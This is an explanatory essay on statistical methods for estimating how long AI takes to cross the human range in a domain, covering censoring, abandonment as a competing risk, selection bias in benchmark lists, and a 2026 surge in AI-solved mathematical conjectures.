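The median here is the first year by which AI has crossed at least half of the domains. The two rows with a median of 10 years agree by coincidence. In both, exactly half of the domains remain uncrossed from year 10 to year 15, so an analyst who takes the midpoint of that interval would report 12.5 years.

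The 55% comes from the Kaplan-Meier estimator. Each domain starts with a weight of 10%. When people abandon three domains at year 8, the estimator in effect divides their 30% equally among the six domains still under observation, which raises the weight of each to 15%. AI later crosses three of those six. Together with the domain crossed at year 5, that makes 10% + 3 × 15% = 55%. The calculation therefore assumes that AI would have crossed half of the abandoned domains by year 20, as it did with the six that remained under observation.

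### Abandonment as a competing event

One can avoid this assumption by asking how often AI crosses the human range in a domain before people abandon it. Abandonment is then a *competing event*, one that prevents the outcome of interest. Medical researchers use this approach when patients may die before they relapse.

Alligon and colleagues cite a European analysis of patients who had received stem-cell transplants. The estimated chance of relapse within five years was 51.5% when the analysts treated deaths as ordinary censoring and 31.6% when they treated death as a competing event. The first method overestimates how many patients relapse because it treats patients who have died as if they could still relapse.

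For the ten domains, the equivalent calculation multiplies the share still uncrossed and in progress at each date by the chance of a crossing then, and adds up the results. Year 5 contributes 100% × 1/10 = 10%. At year 8 people abandon three of the domains, which leaves 60% in progress. Year 10 then contributes 60% × 1/6 = 10%, and the crossings at years 15 and 20 add 10% each. The total is 40%, which matches a simple count of four crossings in ten domains. Unlike the simple count, this method still works when some domains have only been in progress for a short time.

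The 40% figure assumes that people give up on domains as often as they did in the data, so it is relevant to forecasting what will happen to a typical new benchmark. The 55% figure estimates what would happen if nobody gave up. It is the one to use when forecasting a domain that several companies are determined to pursue, but its accuracy depends on the assumption made about the abandoned domains.

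Abandonment also differs from death because it can be reversed. A new team may take up an old game, so whoever compiles the data needs a rule for whether a later crossing counts. The 40% figure counts only crossings completed before a domain was first abandoned.

### Domains that AI never crosses

All the formulas so far that use a mean crossing time assume that AI will eventually cross every domain. An alternative is to let a share p remain uncrossed forever:

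S(t) = p + (1 − p) × S₀(t)

Here S₀(t) is the survival function for the domains that AI will eventually cross. Medical statisticians call this a *cure model*, because in their work p is often the share of patients who are cured and so will never relapse.

In the ten-domain example, the Kaplan-Meier curve stays at 45% from year 20 to year 30. This is weak evidence that AI will never cross about 45% of domains, because only three domains remain under observation during those ten years. If crossing times are exponential with a mean of 41 years, there is a 48% chance that AI would cross none of the three in that time. A flat stretch is much stronger evidence when it includes many domains and lasts for many years.

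Fitting the formula to the example shows how little the data reveal about p. If p is zero and crossing times are exponential, the best estimate of the mean is 164 years at risk divided by four crossings, or 41 years. If p is 40%, the best-fitting mean for the remaining domains is about 22 years, and the data are 81% as likely as under the first model. The two models are therefore almost equally consistent with the data. (Both treat abandonment as uninformative.)

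The two models also give similar estimates for the period already observed, with 52% of domains crossed by year 30 under the first and 45% under the second. By year 60, the estimates diverge to 77% and 56%. A compiler might have to wait decades to learn which model is more accurate, but the choice between them greatly affects long-term forecasts.

### Why more data would not settle it

The ten records would be the same whether AI had been one day away from crossing the human range in the abandoned domains or could never have crossed it. Collecting more records of the same kind would not help distinguish these cases. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved this for animals exposed to several causes of death, and the proof also applies to crossings and abandonment.

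Each domain can be thought of as having two times: how long AI would take to cross the human range if people never gave up, and how long people would persist if AI never crossed it. The data record only the shorter time and which of the two it was. Tsiatis showed that infinitely many joint distributions of the two times fit such data perfectly, always including one in which the times are independent, as the Kaplan-Meier estimator assumes. A good fit is therefore no evidence that abandonment is unrelated to how long crossing would have taken.

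The error can be large. In an example from Tsiatis, recast in terms of AI, the chance that a crossing would take more than t years and that people would persist for more than c years is

exp(−0.1t − 0.2c − 0.02tc).

In one model, crossings take ten years on average, people would persist for an average of five, and they tend to give up early on the domains that would take longest. The true median crossing time is 6.9 years, but the Kaplan-Meier estimate of it would approach 4.7 years even with unlimited data. If everyone had persisted, AI would not yet have crossed the human range in 37% of domains after ten years, but the estimate would be 14%.

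Analysts can get a single answer by making other assumptions. *Dependent censoring based on copulas* (2021) explains that if they specify the mathematical form of both distributions and of the connection between the two times, they can estimate the strength of that connection under certain conditions. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) shows that recorded characteristics of each case can also resolve the problem under certain conditions. For AI, these characteristics might include the number of researchers in a domain or the prize money available. With only a few dozen domains, though, the answer would depend mostly on the assumptions.

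A compiler can often get more useful data by asking a team why it stopped and recording how far AI was from the top of the human range at the time. If the test still exists, someone can also run a current AI model on it. If the model beats the best human score, the crossing happened between the last old result and the new one, and the compiler can treat its date as interval-censored. Retesting is easy for a set of written questions but harder for StarCraft, where a fair test needs top professionals.

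### When to report bounds

If nobody knows why people stopped, an analyst can report the lowest and highest estimates consistent with the data. The lower bound counts only recorded crossings. The upper bound assumes that AI would have crossed the human range in each abandoned domain when people gave up. Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models*, attribute these bounds to Peterson (1976) and explain that the data alone cannot narrow them.

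| Years since entry | Lower bound for share crossed | Kaplan-Meier estimate | Upper bound for share crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 15 | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| 20 | 40% | 55% | 70% |

The distance between the bounds is the share of domains abandoned by that date. Before year 8 it is zero, and all the methods that include the unfinished domains give the same result. After that it is 30 percentage points. If the list also includes domains that AI entered recently, the strict bounds are wider because the outcomes of those domains are unknown too. It is usually sensible to keep the Kaplan-Meier assumption for domains still in progress at the closing date and use the extreme assumptions only for abandoned ones.

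A single estimate is adequate when people have abandoned few domains, or when they stopped for reasons clearly unrelated to difficulty. Bounds are better when abandonment is common and its causes are mixed or unknown, as with old AI benchmarks. Even wide bounds can be enough to reject a claim. In this example, AI could have crossed the human range in at most 40% of the domains by year 9 under any assumption, so the claim that it does so in most of them within nine years is false. The bounds do not determine whether it does so in most of them within 20 years.

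Knowing something about why people stopped can narrow the range. If all three teams quit because progress was slow, it is reasonable to assume that AI would have crossed their domains no faster than the others, so the share crossed by year 20 lies between 40% and 55%. If they quit after publicised wins near the top of the human range, the share probably lies between 55% and 70%. One can also assume intermediate hazards for the abandoned domains. The share is 49% if the hazard there would have been half that in the other domains, and 62.5% if it would have been twice as high.

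Willems and colleagues describe Peterson's bounds as generally wide and uninformative, and propose a method that gives more informative results when each case has recorded characteristics. The analyst assumes a form for how these characteristics affect the share crossed by a given date, but nothing about why observation stopped. The method gives a range for each effect. With enough domains, this could show whether AI crosses the human range faster in games than in physical tasks, even if researchers abandon the two for different reasons.

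Peterson's bounds do not account for sampling error. If the ten domains are a random sample from a larger population, the 95% confidence interval for the lower bound at year 20 starts at 12%, and the interval for the upper bound ends at 93%.

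## Domains chosen because they were famous, tractable or well documented

A compiler can record every stalled and abandoned domain correctly and still get a misleading average if the domains on the list are unusual. Compilers tend to choose domains that are famous, well documented or suited to AI. Some of these preferences shorten the recorded crossing times and others lengthen them.

### How each preference changes the times

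AI takes less time to cross the human range in tractable domains, so a list that favours them will contain short crossing times. Grace noted in 2015 that where AI had clearly gone from subhuman to superhuman within years rather than decades, the problem was usually an easy or narrow one, such as arithmetic or a simple board game.

The easiest domains can also be missing. The commenter on Slate Star Codex named two tasks at which people and computers don't compete. Computers would easily win at compiling spreadsheets, and in 2017 they had no chance at political glad-handing. If people only stage close contests, the lists leave out some very fast crossings as well as some that have barely begun.

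Fame tends to attract money and researchers, which should shorten a crossing, but Go shows that the investment can come late. In a 2021 debate with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, who expects AI progress to be gradual, said that there had been "extremely little investment" in Go programs before DeepMind's AlphaGo. He measured progress in stones, the unit Go players use for handicaps. By his figures, programs gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015 and had reached a strong amateur level by 2012. About four years later, AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger but still one or two stones short of the best humans.

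At one stone a year, programs would have finished gaining those five to seven stones between 2017 and 2019. AI passed the best player in 2017, so by these figures DeepMind's effort shortened a crossing of more than 30 years by two years at most. Most of the extra progress came above the human range, where Christiano guessed that the later AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of the trend. These figures are disputed. Christiano admitted that he had understated how much of the jump lay below the level of the best humans, and Yudkowsky thought that going from strong amateur to top professional was an enormous leap to make in four years.

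Other domains are famous because AI has struggled with them for so long. Professionals were still beating Go programs in 2015, 18 years after Deep Blue's win at chess, which made AlphaGo's victory more newsworthy. If compilers choose domains that are famous for this reason, their lists will contain too many long crossings.

Good records often go together with fame. Ott and colleagues found that the most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others combined, and that the same was true of the top 5% of image datasets. They also compared 20 popular datasets from 2018 with 20 unpopular ones. Seven of the popular datasets had their own public leaderboard and none of the unpopular ones did. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the unpopular ones.

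A strict standard of evidence can also change the measured crossing time of a domain that is included. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* includes a game only if it was public enough for the site's compiler to know of it, a leading program played it on a full-sized board, the human had a known rating, and the handicap was known and below 18 stones. These are sensible rules for a graph, but they exclude many games by early programs, which seldom played in human tournaments. Anyone who dated the start of the crossing from the first game on the graph would probably date it too late and underestimate the crossing time.

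Benchmarks often omit tasks that are hard to score. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) matched 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks to 1,016 occupations in the United States. The tasks centred on programming, whereas most employment and economic value lie elsewhere. Ott and colleagues mention an earlier study in which they asked what clinicians most wanted AI to do. The most urgent requests included help with documentation and administrative work, for which there were no benchmarks.

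AI probably takes longer to cross the human range in tasks without a clear score, because developers can improve a program more easily when they have a score to aim for. But this is hard to check, since those tasks have no recorded crossing times.

### Long crossings in board games

Right truncation makes AI look too fast in a list of finished crossings if the list is otherwise a fair sample of domains. But a preference for certain types of domain can make AI look too slow, and this effect may be the larger of the two.

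The AI Impacts list is a good test, because four of its six domains are games. The games have a mean crossing time of 34.5 years, compared with 6.5 for the two image tasks. They also seem to be slow compared with other games. Grace put backgammon at about two decades, and *AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives 18 years for Limit Hold 'Em poker. Adding these two lowers the mean for games to about 29 years. This is weak evidence, partly because the poker figure is measured from a program that was already better than average.

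The overall mean of about 25 years could be too high or too low, depending on how long crossings take in the domains that AI Impacts left out. Suppose games make up a tenth of all domains and take 34.5 years on average. The true mean is then below 25 years only if crossings in the other domains average less than about 24 years. The two image tasks were much faster than that. However, AI has been in the human range in driving for at least 12 years without matching people on all roads, and it may not yet have entered the range in housework.

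The long times may also reflect the period more than anything about games. AI entered the human range in chess and draughts in the 1950s, when computers were extremely slow. Only one game and one image task on the list, StarCraft and diabetic retinopathy, began at about the same time as each other. AI entered the range in StarCraft in 1998 and took 21 years to cross it. The record for diabetic retinopathy starts in 1996 and lasts 10 or 20 years, depending on which of Johnson's figures one uses. The 20-year figure is almost equal to StarCraft's, even though it covers only the last stretch below expert level.

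Christiano and Yudkowsky debated a similar kind of selection. Yudkowsky suggested that people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry that has one. Christiano replied that his side had not handpicked its examples of gradual progress and had looked at all the examples it could find. This answers the charge of cherry-picking but does not make the examples representative, because famous and well-documented cases are the easiest to find.

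### Scott Alexander and the speed of Go

Even within a single domain, the choice of dates can make AI progress look fast or slow. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) used Go to argue that AI might pass quickly from below human level to far above it. In 1997 the program Handtalk won a prize for beating an 11-year-old child who gave it an 11-stone handicap. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one.

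Alexander wrote that AI took eighteen years to go from "dumber than children" to better than any human, and six months to go from never having beaten a professional to beating a champion. When he quoted the passage on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2017, the first figure was twenty years. The period from 1997 to 2016 is nineteen years. Other starting points give even longer times.

| Starting point | End | Duration |
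|---|---|---|
| September 2015, no program has beaten a professional in an even game | March 2016 | 6 months |
| 1997, Handtalk beats a child with an 11-stone handicap | March 2016 | About 19 years |
| Before 1987, programs pass human beginners | 2017 | More than 30 years |
| 1968, first known Go program | 2017 | 49 years |

All four durations fit the same history, but only the one that starts with beginners is a crossing time. The six months cover just the top of the human range, since even a weak professional is far better than most people who play Go. They also begin just before AlphaGo's first win over a professional, in October 2015, so they leave out the decades of slower progress that led up to it.

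The 1997 contest is a poor starting point too. Grace estimates that programs had passed human beginners at least ten years earlier. The handicap shows that Handtalk was much weaker than its opponent, but Alexander does not say how strong the child was, and a talented 11-year-old can be far better than an adult beginner. The game would count under computer-go.info's rules only if the child had a known rating.

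Alexander changed his mind when he saw more examples. In 2017 he wrote that he had found Yudkowsky's argument for a rapid crossing really convincing and had thought the data supported it. He then found Grace's evidence of gradual progress in chess and Go "very convincing" too, and concluded that computers had taken decades to cross the human range in one field after another. Several domains are better evidence than one dramatic match, but most of the fields with clear records were board games, which Grace had warned could all be exceptions.

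The same choice came up again in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 post on Alexander's later blog, Astral Codex Ten. Yudkowsky's examples of sudden progress included AlphaGo, while Christiano's examples of gradual progress included chess engines. Alexander calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and says there are so many possible comparisons that people can get whatever result they want.

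### Sixty language-model benchmarks

Benchmarks for language models allow a larger sample, chosen by written rules. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 of these benchmarks. They began with 61 reports published between January 2022 and November 2025 by major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. These reports used 190 different benchmarks, and a search of highly cited research papers added only two more.

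The researchers then removed most of these. A benchmark from the developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them. All benchmarks also needed public documentation, a clear scoring procedure, text-only questions and a reasonably up-to-date leaderboard with several models. Finally, the researchers searched for more benchmarks to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. The rules are explicit, but they favour benchmarks that are popular and easy to score.

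Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark *saturated* when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest score that seems attainable. They call it *stagnated* if the scores are equally close but well below that ceiling. Neither definition involves human performance. AI can pass the best humans on a benchmark that still separates strong models from weaker ones, and the leading models can score nearly the same while well below human level. The date a benchmark becomes saturated is therefore not the date AI finishes crossing the human range.

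To measure saturation, the researchers took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divided it by the estimated random error in that gap. If the result is R, their saturation index is

S = e^(−R²).

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. The researchers count an index of at least 0.7 as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 met that threshold, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

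Saturation and stagnation are defined separately, but the index does not distinguish them because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 even though the leading models scored only about 79% on it. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that this is stagnation. AI may therefore have been only temporarily stuck on some of the 29 benchmarks.

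The count of 29 also depends on how the random error is estimated. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, the researchers treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n, which makes the error look much larger. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the saturation index is 0.92. If all 500 questions counted in full, the same formula would give 0.14, which is low saturation on their scale. When they tried this alternative on all the benchmarks, the ranking changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same category. Their data are therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

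Of the benchmarks released within the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The age trend was not statistically significant. In a model that included many properties at once, however, age and the number of questions had the most consistent links with saturation, and benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated.

The study also tested whether a benchmark's fame was related to its saturation. Benchmarks with more citations tended to be more saturated, but they were also older. After controlling for age, the correlation between citations and saturation was 0.22. If there were no real link, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in eight (p = 0.12). The number of developers' reports that used a benchmark had almost no correlation with saturation (0.05).

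These results do not rule out an effect of fame. The five-report rule had already removed most obscure benchmarks, so the study mainly compares well-known benchmarks with very well-known ones. In a sample of 60, a moderate link could also easily fail to reach statistical significance.

### Durations from a single snapshot

Akhtar and colleagues recorded whether each benchmark was saturated on one date, not when it became saturated. A benchmark that was saturated at 20 months old took at most 20 months to saturate, while one still unsaturated at that age will take longer or never saturate. Statisticians call such records *current status data*. Each record gives only an upper or lower limit on the time to saturation, but with enough benchmarks of every age, the share saturated at each age shows how those times are distributed.

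This works only if saturation is permanent, benchmarks from every year saturate at the same pace, and benchmarks stay in the sample whether or not they are saturated. The data do not fit the simplest version, in which the hazard is constant. Suppose the younger benchmarks are 12 months old on average and the older ones 80 months. If 42.9% saturate in the first year, about 98% should be saturated after 80 months, but the actual figure was 54.5%.

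Newer benchmarks may become saturated faster because AI is improving faster, or some benchmarks may be very resistant to saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found that several benchmarks written by experts, including BIG-Bench Hard and the visual-puzzle test ARC-AGI, were still unsaturated after long use. A single snapshot cannot separate these explanations. Their leaderboards also included models from 2025, such as GPT-5, so a snapshot taken now would probably classify some benchmarks differently.

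The selection rules are a third possible explanation. Developers have little reason to keep reporting a benchmark that no longer distinguishes their models, so the five-report rule may have removed many old benchmarks that became saturated before 2022. Suppose 80 of 100 benchmarks more than 60 months old were saturated. If developers had dropped 60 of the saturated ones and five of the others, 20 of the remaining 35 would be saturated, or 57% instead of the true 80%.

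The rules did not remove all such benchmarks, since the sample still includes GLUE and SuperGLUE, on which AI matched humans years ago. Developers may also drop benchmarks on which models are making no progress, which would bias the share in the other direction. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that widely adopted benchmarks may be over-represented, but they do not estimate the effect on their results. One could measure it by following every benchmark published in a given year, including those that developers stopped using.

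### A false link between difficulty and funding

Selection can also create a relationship among listed domains that does not exist among domains in general. Suppose there are 100 domains, half easy and half hard. A fifth of each group is heavily funded, which halves the crossing time. A compiler lists a domain if it is easy or heavily funded, because AI has made visible progress in both cases.

| Domains | Number | Crossing time | On the list |
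|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, heavily funded | 10 | 5 years | Yes |
| Easy, lightly funded | 40 | 10 years | Yes |
| Hard, heavily funded | 10 | 30 years | Yes |
| Hard, lightly funded | 40 | 60 years | No |

Difficulty and funding are unrelated among all 100 domains, but the list leaves out the hard domains without heavy funding. On the list, 20% of the easy domains and 100% of the hard ones have heavy funding, so a reader might wrongly conclude that funders prefer hard problems. Statisticians call this *collider bias*.

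The list also makes it look as if funding slows AI down, because its heavily funded domains took 17.5 years on average and its lightly funded ones took ten. Among all 100 domains, the heavily funded ones averaged 17.5 years and the lightly funded ones 35. The mean crossing time on the list is 12.5 years, far below the mean of 31.5 for all 100 domains.

In practice, people who compile these lists don't follow such a strict rule. Go was hard and, by Christiano's account, poorly funded for decades, but it was famous enough that people kept records. A weaker preference for easy or well-funded domains would still produce some false association. This makes it risky to use a list of crossings to judge whether money speeds up AI, even if the list records the funding for every domain.

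### Reweighting and stratifying

*Stratifying* means comparing domains only with others of the same type. In the funding example, comparing only easy domains gives crossing times of five years with heavy funding and ten years without it, which is the correct effect. The hard domains can't be compared this way because the list contains none with light funding.

*Reweighting* averages the types together but changes how much each one counts. Each domain gets a weight equal to its type's share of the population divided by that type's share of the list. On the AI Impacts list, two thirds of the entries are games and one third are image tasks. If the population were 10% games and 90% image tasks, each game would get a weight of 0.15 and each image task a weight of 2.7. The mean crossing time would then be 0.1 × 34.5 + 0.9 × 6.5 = 9.3 years, instead of about 25.

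The population shares have to come from a source other than the list. For tasks that people do at work, an analyst could use the number of people in each occupation or the amount they earn, as *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* does to judge how well benchmarks cover the economy. These two weightings can give different averages, and neither is a natural fit for domains like chess.

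Both methods also assume that the listed domains of a type are similar to the unlisted ones. If compilers choose the most famous games, giving games less weight reduces their influence but does not correct their average. Reweighting can also make an estimate less precise. In the example, two image tasks carry 90% of the weight, and one of them does not start at beginner level.

Neither reweighting nor stratifying can correct for types of domain that are never listed, because reweighting would require dividing by zero and stratifying would produce an empty group. Suppose that 40% of the population consists of unlisted types, such as caring for patients or managing staff, and that the other 60% has the reweighted mean of 9.3 years. If AI takes an average of five years to cross the unlisted domains, the overall mean is 7.6 years. If it takes 60 years, the overall mean is 29.6. The listed domains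 would be identical in both cases, so no weighting of them could show which mean is right.

To fill the gap, people would have to measure the missing domains. For clinical paperwork, someone could write a test and give it to novices and experienced clinicians. They would also need to run older AI models on it to find out when AI passed the novices, if it already has.

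## The same problem in mathematical conjectures

An open mathematical conjecture resembles a domain that AI has entered but not yet crossed. The time to resolve a conjecture runs from when someone states it to when someone proves or disproves it. Researchers first estimated this time using only solved conjectures, and later included open ones. In 2026, AI began solving conjectures much faster than either kind of estimate had predicted.

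### Eighteen solved problems

P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. It dates from 1971 and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each (Scientific American, *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science*). In December 2010, Arbesman and Courtland tried to forecast in New Scientist when someone would solve it. According to Hisano and Sornette, Arbesman and Courtland calculated what share of 18 solved problems had been solved within a given number of years, and estimated about a 50% chance of a solution by 2024.

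A reader objected that the method "looked only at problems that actually were solved". This is right truncation, and it makes the forecast too high. For example, if each unsolved problem has a 1% chance of being solved each year, mathematicians solve 41% of problems within 53 years, the time from 1971 to 2024. But among problems posed a century ago and since solved, 65% were solved within 53 years.

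In February 2011 New Scientist published a letter from Bolton with a different objection. The forecast assumed that mathematicians would keep solving problems at the same pace, although there were now far more of them, with better techniques and computers. If the objection was right, the forecast could be too low.

### Adding the open conjectures

Hisano and Sornette started from about 160 conjectures listed on Wikipedia and left out 16 that they could not date. Of the remaining 144, 60 were solved and 84 were still open in January 2012. Their best estimate of a conjecture's hazard of being solved was 0.01 a year, or an average wait of 100 years.

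This estimate depends heavily on how fast new conjectures appear. Suppose the hazard is a constant h and the number of new conjectures grows at a rate a. Over a long record, the totals of solved and open conjectures both grow at rate a. Mathematicians solve a fraction h of the open conjectures each year, so the ratio of solved to open conjectures settles at h / a. After removing waits of less than 20 years, Hisano and Sornette had 42 solved conjectures and 80 open ones. With growth of 2% a year, h is 0.02 × 42/80, or 0.0105. This is almost exactly the rate they found by simulation.

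Hisano and Sornette removed the short waits because they thought the list probably left out many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to solve. The open conjectures had been waiting longer than growth of 2% a year allows, which suggests that many younger ones were missing. In their data, at most 22 of the 144 conjectures date from the previous 20 years, whereas about 47 would if growth had been a steady 2%. A conjecture usually needs time to become famous enough for a list, and mathematicians may solve it before then.

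The data were also not enough to determine the shape of the distribution. A log-normal curve with a mean of 137 years, an inverse Gaussian curve with a mean of 72 years and a Burr curve with no finite mean all fitted about as well as the exponential.

Hisano and Sornette calculated a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024, and judged the earlier figure of 50% "rather optimistic" but of the right order of magnitude. Their figure equals 1 − e^(−0.53), which suggests that they counted all 53 years from 1971. But 41 of those years had already passed without a solution by 2012, so the forecast should have covered only the remaining 12. At 1% a year, the chance of a solution in that time is 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11%. If the hazard grows by 2% a year with the number of mathematicians, the chance is still only about 13%. Including the open conjectures had corrected the estimate of the hazard,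 but counting the years before 2012 made the forecast more than three times too high.

Nobody settled P versus NP by 2024, but one unsolved problem is little evidence about the forecasts. That outcome was less than twice as likely if the chance of a solution was 11% as it was if the chance was 50%. The problem was still open in August 2026. Around then, a comment on Understanding AI reported that OpenAI had tried its new model on the Clay Institute's problems without success.

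### A longer half-life

AI Impacts repeated the exercise with the Kaplan-Meier estimator. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a list of conjectures that the group found on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the estimates closely. On that curve, half of the conjectures would still be open 117 years after being posed.

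Hisano and Sornette's rate of 0.01 gives a half-life of 69 years, while a half-life of 117 years corresponds to a rate of 0.0059 and an average wait of 169 years. The two studies used different methods on similar lists, and a modest error in one assumption could account for the difference. If the number of conjectures had grown by 1.1% a year instead of 2%, the ratio of 42 to 80 would also give a rate of about 0.006.

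Bergal lists several biases that the Kaplan-Meier estimator cannot remove. People may more readily remember old conjectures that were solved, which makes waits look too short, and conjectures that were hard, which makes waits look too long. Recent solutions are probably easier to remember too. The right-hand end of the curve is based on few conjectures. Its last point, at 750 years, is zero, and AI Impacts left it out of the fit because the spreadsheet function could not use a zero.

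| Source of the rate | Chance of solving by 2024 a problem still open in 2012 | Expected solutions in six months among 100 open problems |
|---|---|---|
| Hisano and Sornette, 0.01 a year | 11% | 0.5 |
| AI Impacts, half-life of 117 years | 7% | 0.3 |

The two estimates agree well enough for most purposes. Both imply that someone with a list of 100 famous open problems would wait, on average, a year or more for the next solution.

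### Thirty-two solutions in six months

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is 64 times the number that a rate of 0.01 predicts. If all 100 were open at the start, the hazard over those months was about 77% a year. One of the solutions was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it on 20 November with the help of the company's internal AI models.

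By the same count, mathematicians resolved fewer than 32 of these problems from 1992 to 2025, and never more than four in a year. At a rate of 0.01 a year, they would have resolved about 29 over those 34 years if all 100 problems were open in 1992. The old rate may therefore have been reasonable until very recently.

djbinder ranked the problems by how often papers mention them. A ranking of this kind favours famous problems, as Wikipedia's list does, so the comparison with the older estimates is fairly close. It can also favour solved problems if it counts papers that discuss the solution. But this could not explain a difference of such size. At 1% a year, 32 solutions in six months would require about 6,400 open problems, and the ranking would have to pick out every one that was solved.

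A list of conjectures fixed in advance supports the same conclusion. In August 2026 Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, looked at the 652 that were still open and chose the ones he found most interesting and apparently most difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, turned them into 68 conjectures for testing AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October. At a rate of 0.01 per conjecture per year, we would expect fewer than 0.2 solutions in three months.

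The surge seems to have extended beyond problems that a single counterexample can settle. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

### Time since posing and calendar year

Both older studies included open conjectures, but their methods treat a year of work in 1950 the same as one in 2026, so neither would have predicted the surge. If the hazard rate changes over calendar time, a forecast can be badly wrong even when the list of conjectures is complete.

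Hisano and Sornette did have some evidence that the hazard was changing. In their data, the total number of solved conjectures grew by 3.5% a year between 1850 and 2000, while the number posed grew by 2%. With a constant hazard, the two should eventually grow at the same rate. The difference could mean that the hazard was rising by about 1.5% a year, or that Wikipedia's editors had included too many recent solutions. Even at that rate, a hazard of 1% in 2012 would have risen to only 1.2% by 2026. An analyst who extended the trend would have expected 0.6 solutions in djbinder's six months.

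To separate the two effects, one can let the hazard depend on both the time t since someone posed the conjecture and the calendar year y:

h(t, y) = h₀(t) × k(y)

Here h₀(t) describes how the hazard changes as a conjecture gets older, and k(y) is a factor that applies to conjectures of every age in year y. The analyst groups each conjecture's open years by age and calendar period, then divides the number of solutions in each group by the years at risk in that group. The following figures are invented.

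| Time since posing | Period | Years at risk | Solutions | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 years | Before June 2026 | 2,000 | 30 | 1.5% |
| More than 50 years | Before June 2026 | 4,000 | 30 | 0.75% |
| Up to 50 years | June to November 2026 | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| More than 50 years | June to November 2026 | 30 | 9 | 30% |

Younger conjectures have twice the hazard of older ones in both periods, and the hazard at both ages is 40 times as high in late 2026 as it was earlier. So if k is 1 before June 2026, it is 40 afterwards.

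An analyst who combined the two periods would get hazards of 2.1% for younger conjectures and 1.0% for older ones. Both are about 30 times too low for late 2026, because the earlier period contributes 6,000 years at risk and the later one only 50. The Kaplan-Meier estimator has the same problem if time is measured from when each conjecture was posed. It would record the proof of the Riemann hypothesis at 167 years and the solution of a conjecture from 2020 at six, though both came from the same burst of progress.

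The model still can't predict future values of k. In the example, an old conjecture has a 45% chance of being solved within the next two years if k stays at 40, and a 1.5% chance if k falls back to 1. Past waiting times don't help determine which will happen, even with a longer list.

Even if AI keeps improving, k might fall because AI may already have solved the conjectures within its reach, leaving harder ones. In September 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao warned that good open problems might become scarce. Anyone can invent new problems, such as finding an extremely remote digit of pi, but Tao (2026) points out that most would teach mathematicians nothing. Replacing solved conjectures with such problems would change the population being measured.

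It can also be hard to tell a calendar effect from a difference between older and newer conjectures. The calendar year is the year a conjecture was posed plus its age, so a hazard that rises by 1% per calendar year could equally be one that rises by 1% with each year of age and by 1% with each later year of posing. A sudden jump at every age, as in 2026, does not have this problem, because no gradual trend in age or year of posing would produce it.

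### When one model works on many domains

Most of the programs behind the AI Impacts crossing times were each built for a single task. A better chess program did little for Go, so one could treat the two crossings as roughly separate events, apart from their shared dependence on faster computers. A general model, however, can attempt thousands of conjectures as soon as it is ready. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, writes that a link to the problem statement should be enough to get such a model started.

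This makes the number of crossings in a year much harder to predict. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of crossing each of 100 domains next year. If the crossings are independent, the chance of none is 0.6% and the chance of 20 or more is below one in a million. Now suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that a company releases a model that crosses 50 of the domains, and that otherwise AI crosses none. Each domain still has a 5% chance and the expected number is still five, but the chance of no crossings is now 90% and the chance of 20 or more is 10%.

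Several years without a crossing would be strong evidence of a low hazard in the first case and weak evidence in the second. The usual confidence intervals assume the first case. If three new models account for 30 crossings, those crossings are closer to three observations than to 30 for forecasting what the next model will do. Conjectures can also be linked by the mathematics itself. Seven of the problems Bloom chose concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom say a single new insight might settle all seven, although they would find that surprising.

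Crossing times also become less informative about difficulty. If AI entered one domain in 1996 and another in 2024, and the same model crosses both in 2026, the crossing times are 30 years and 2 years, and the difference comes entirely from the entry dates. A list full of such pairs would show a steep speed-up when sorted by entry date. It would also depend heavily on when the compiler stopped adding to it. A compiler who stopped in May 2026 would have missed all 32 of djbinder's solutions.

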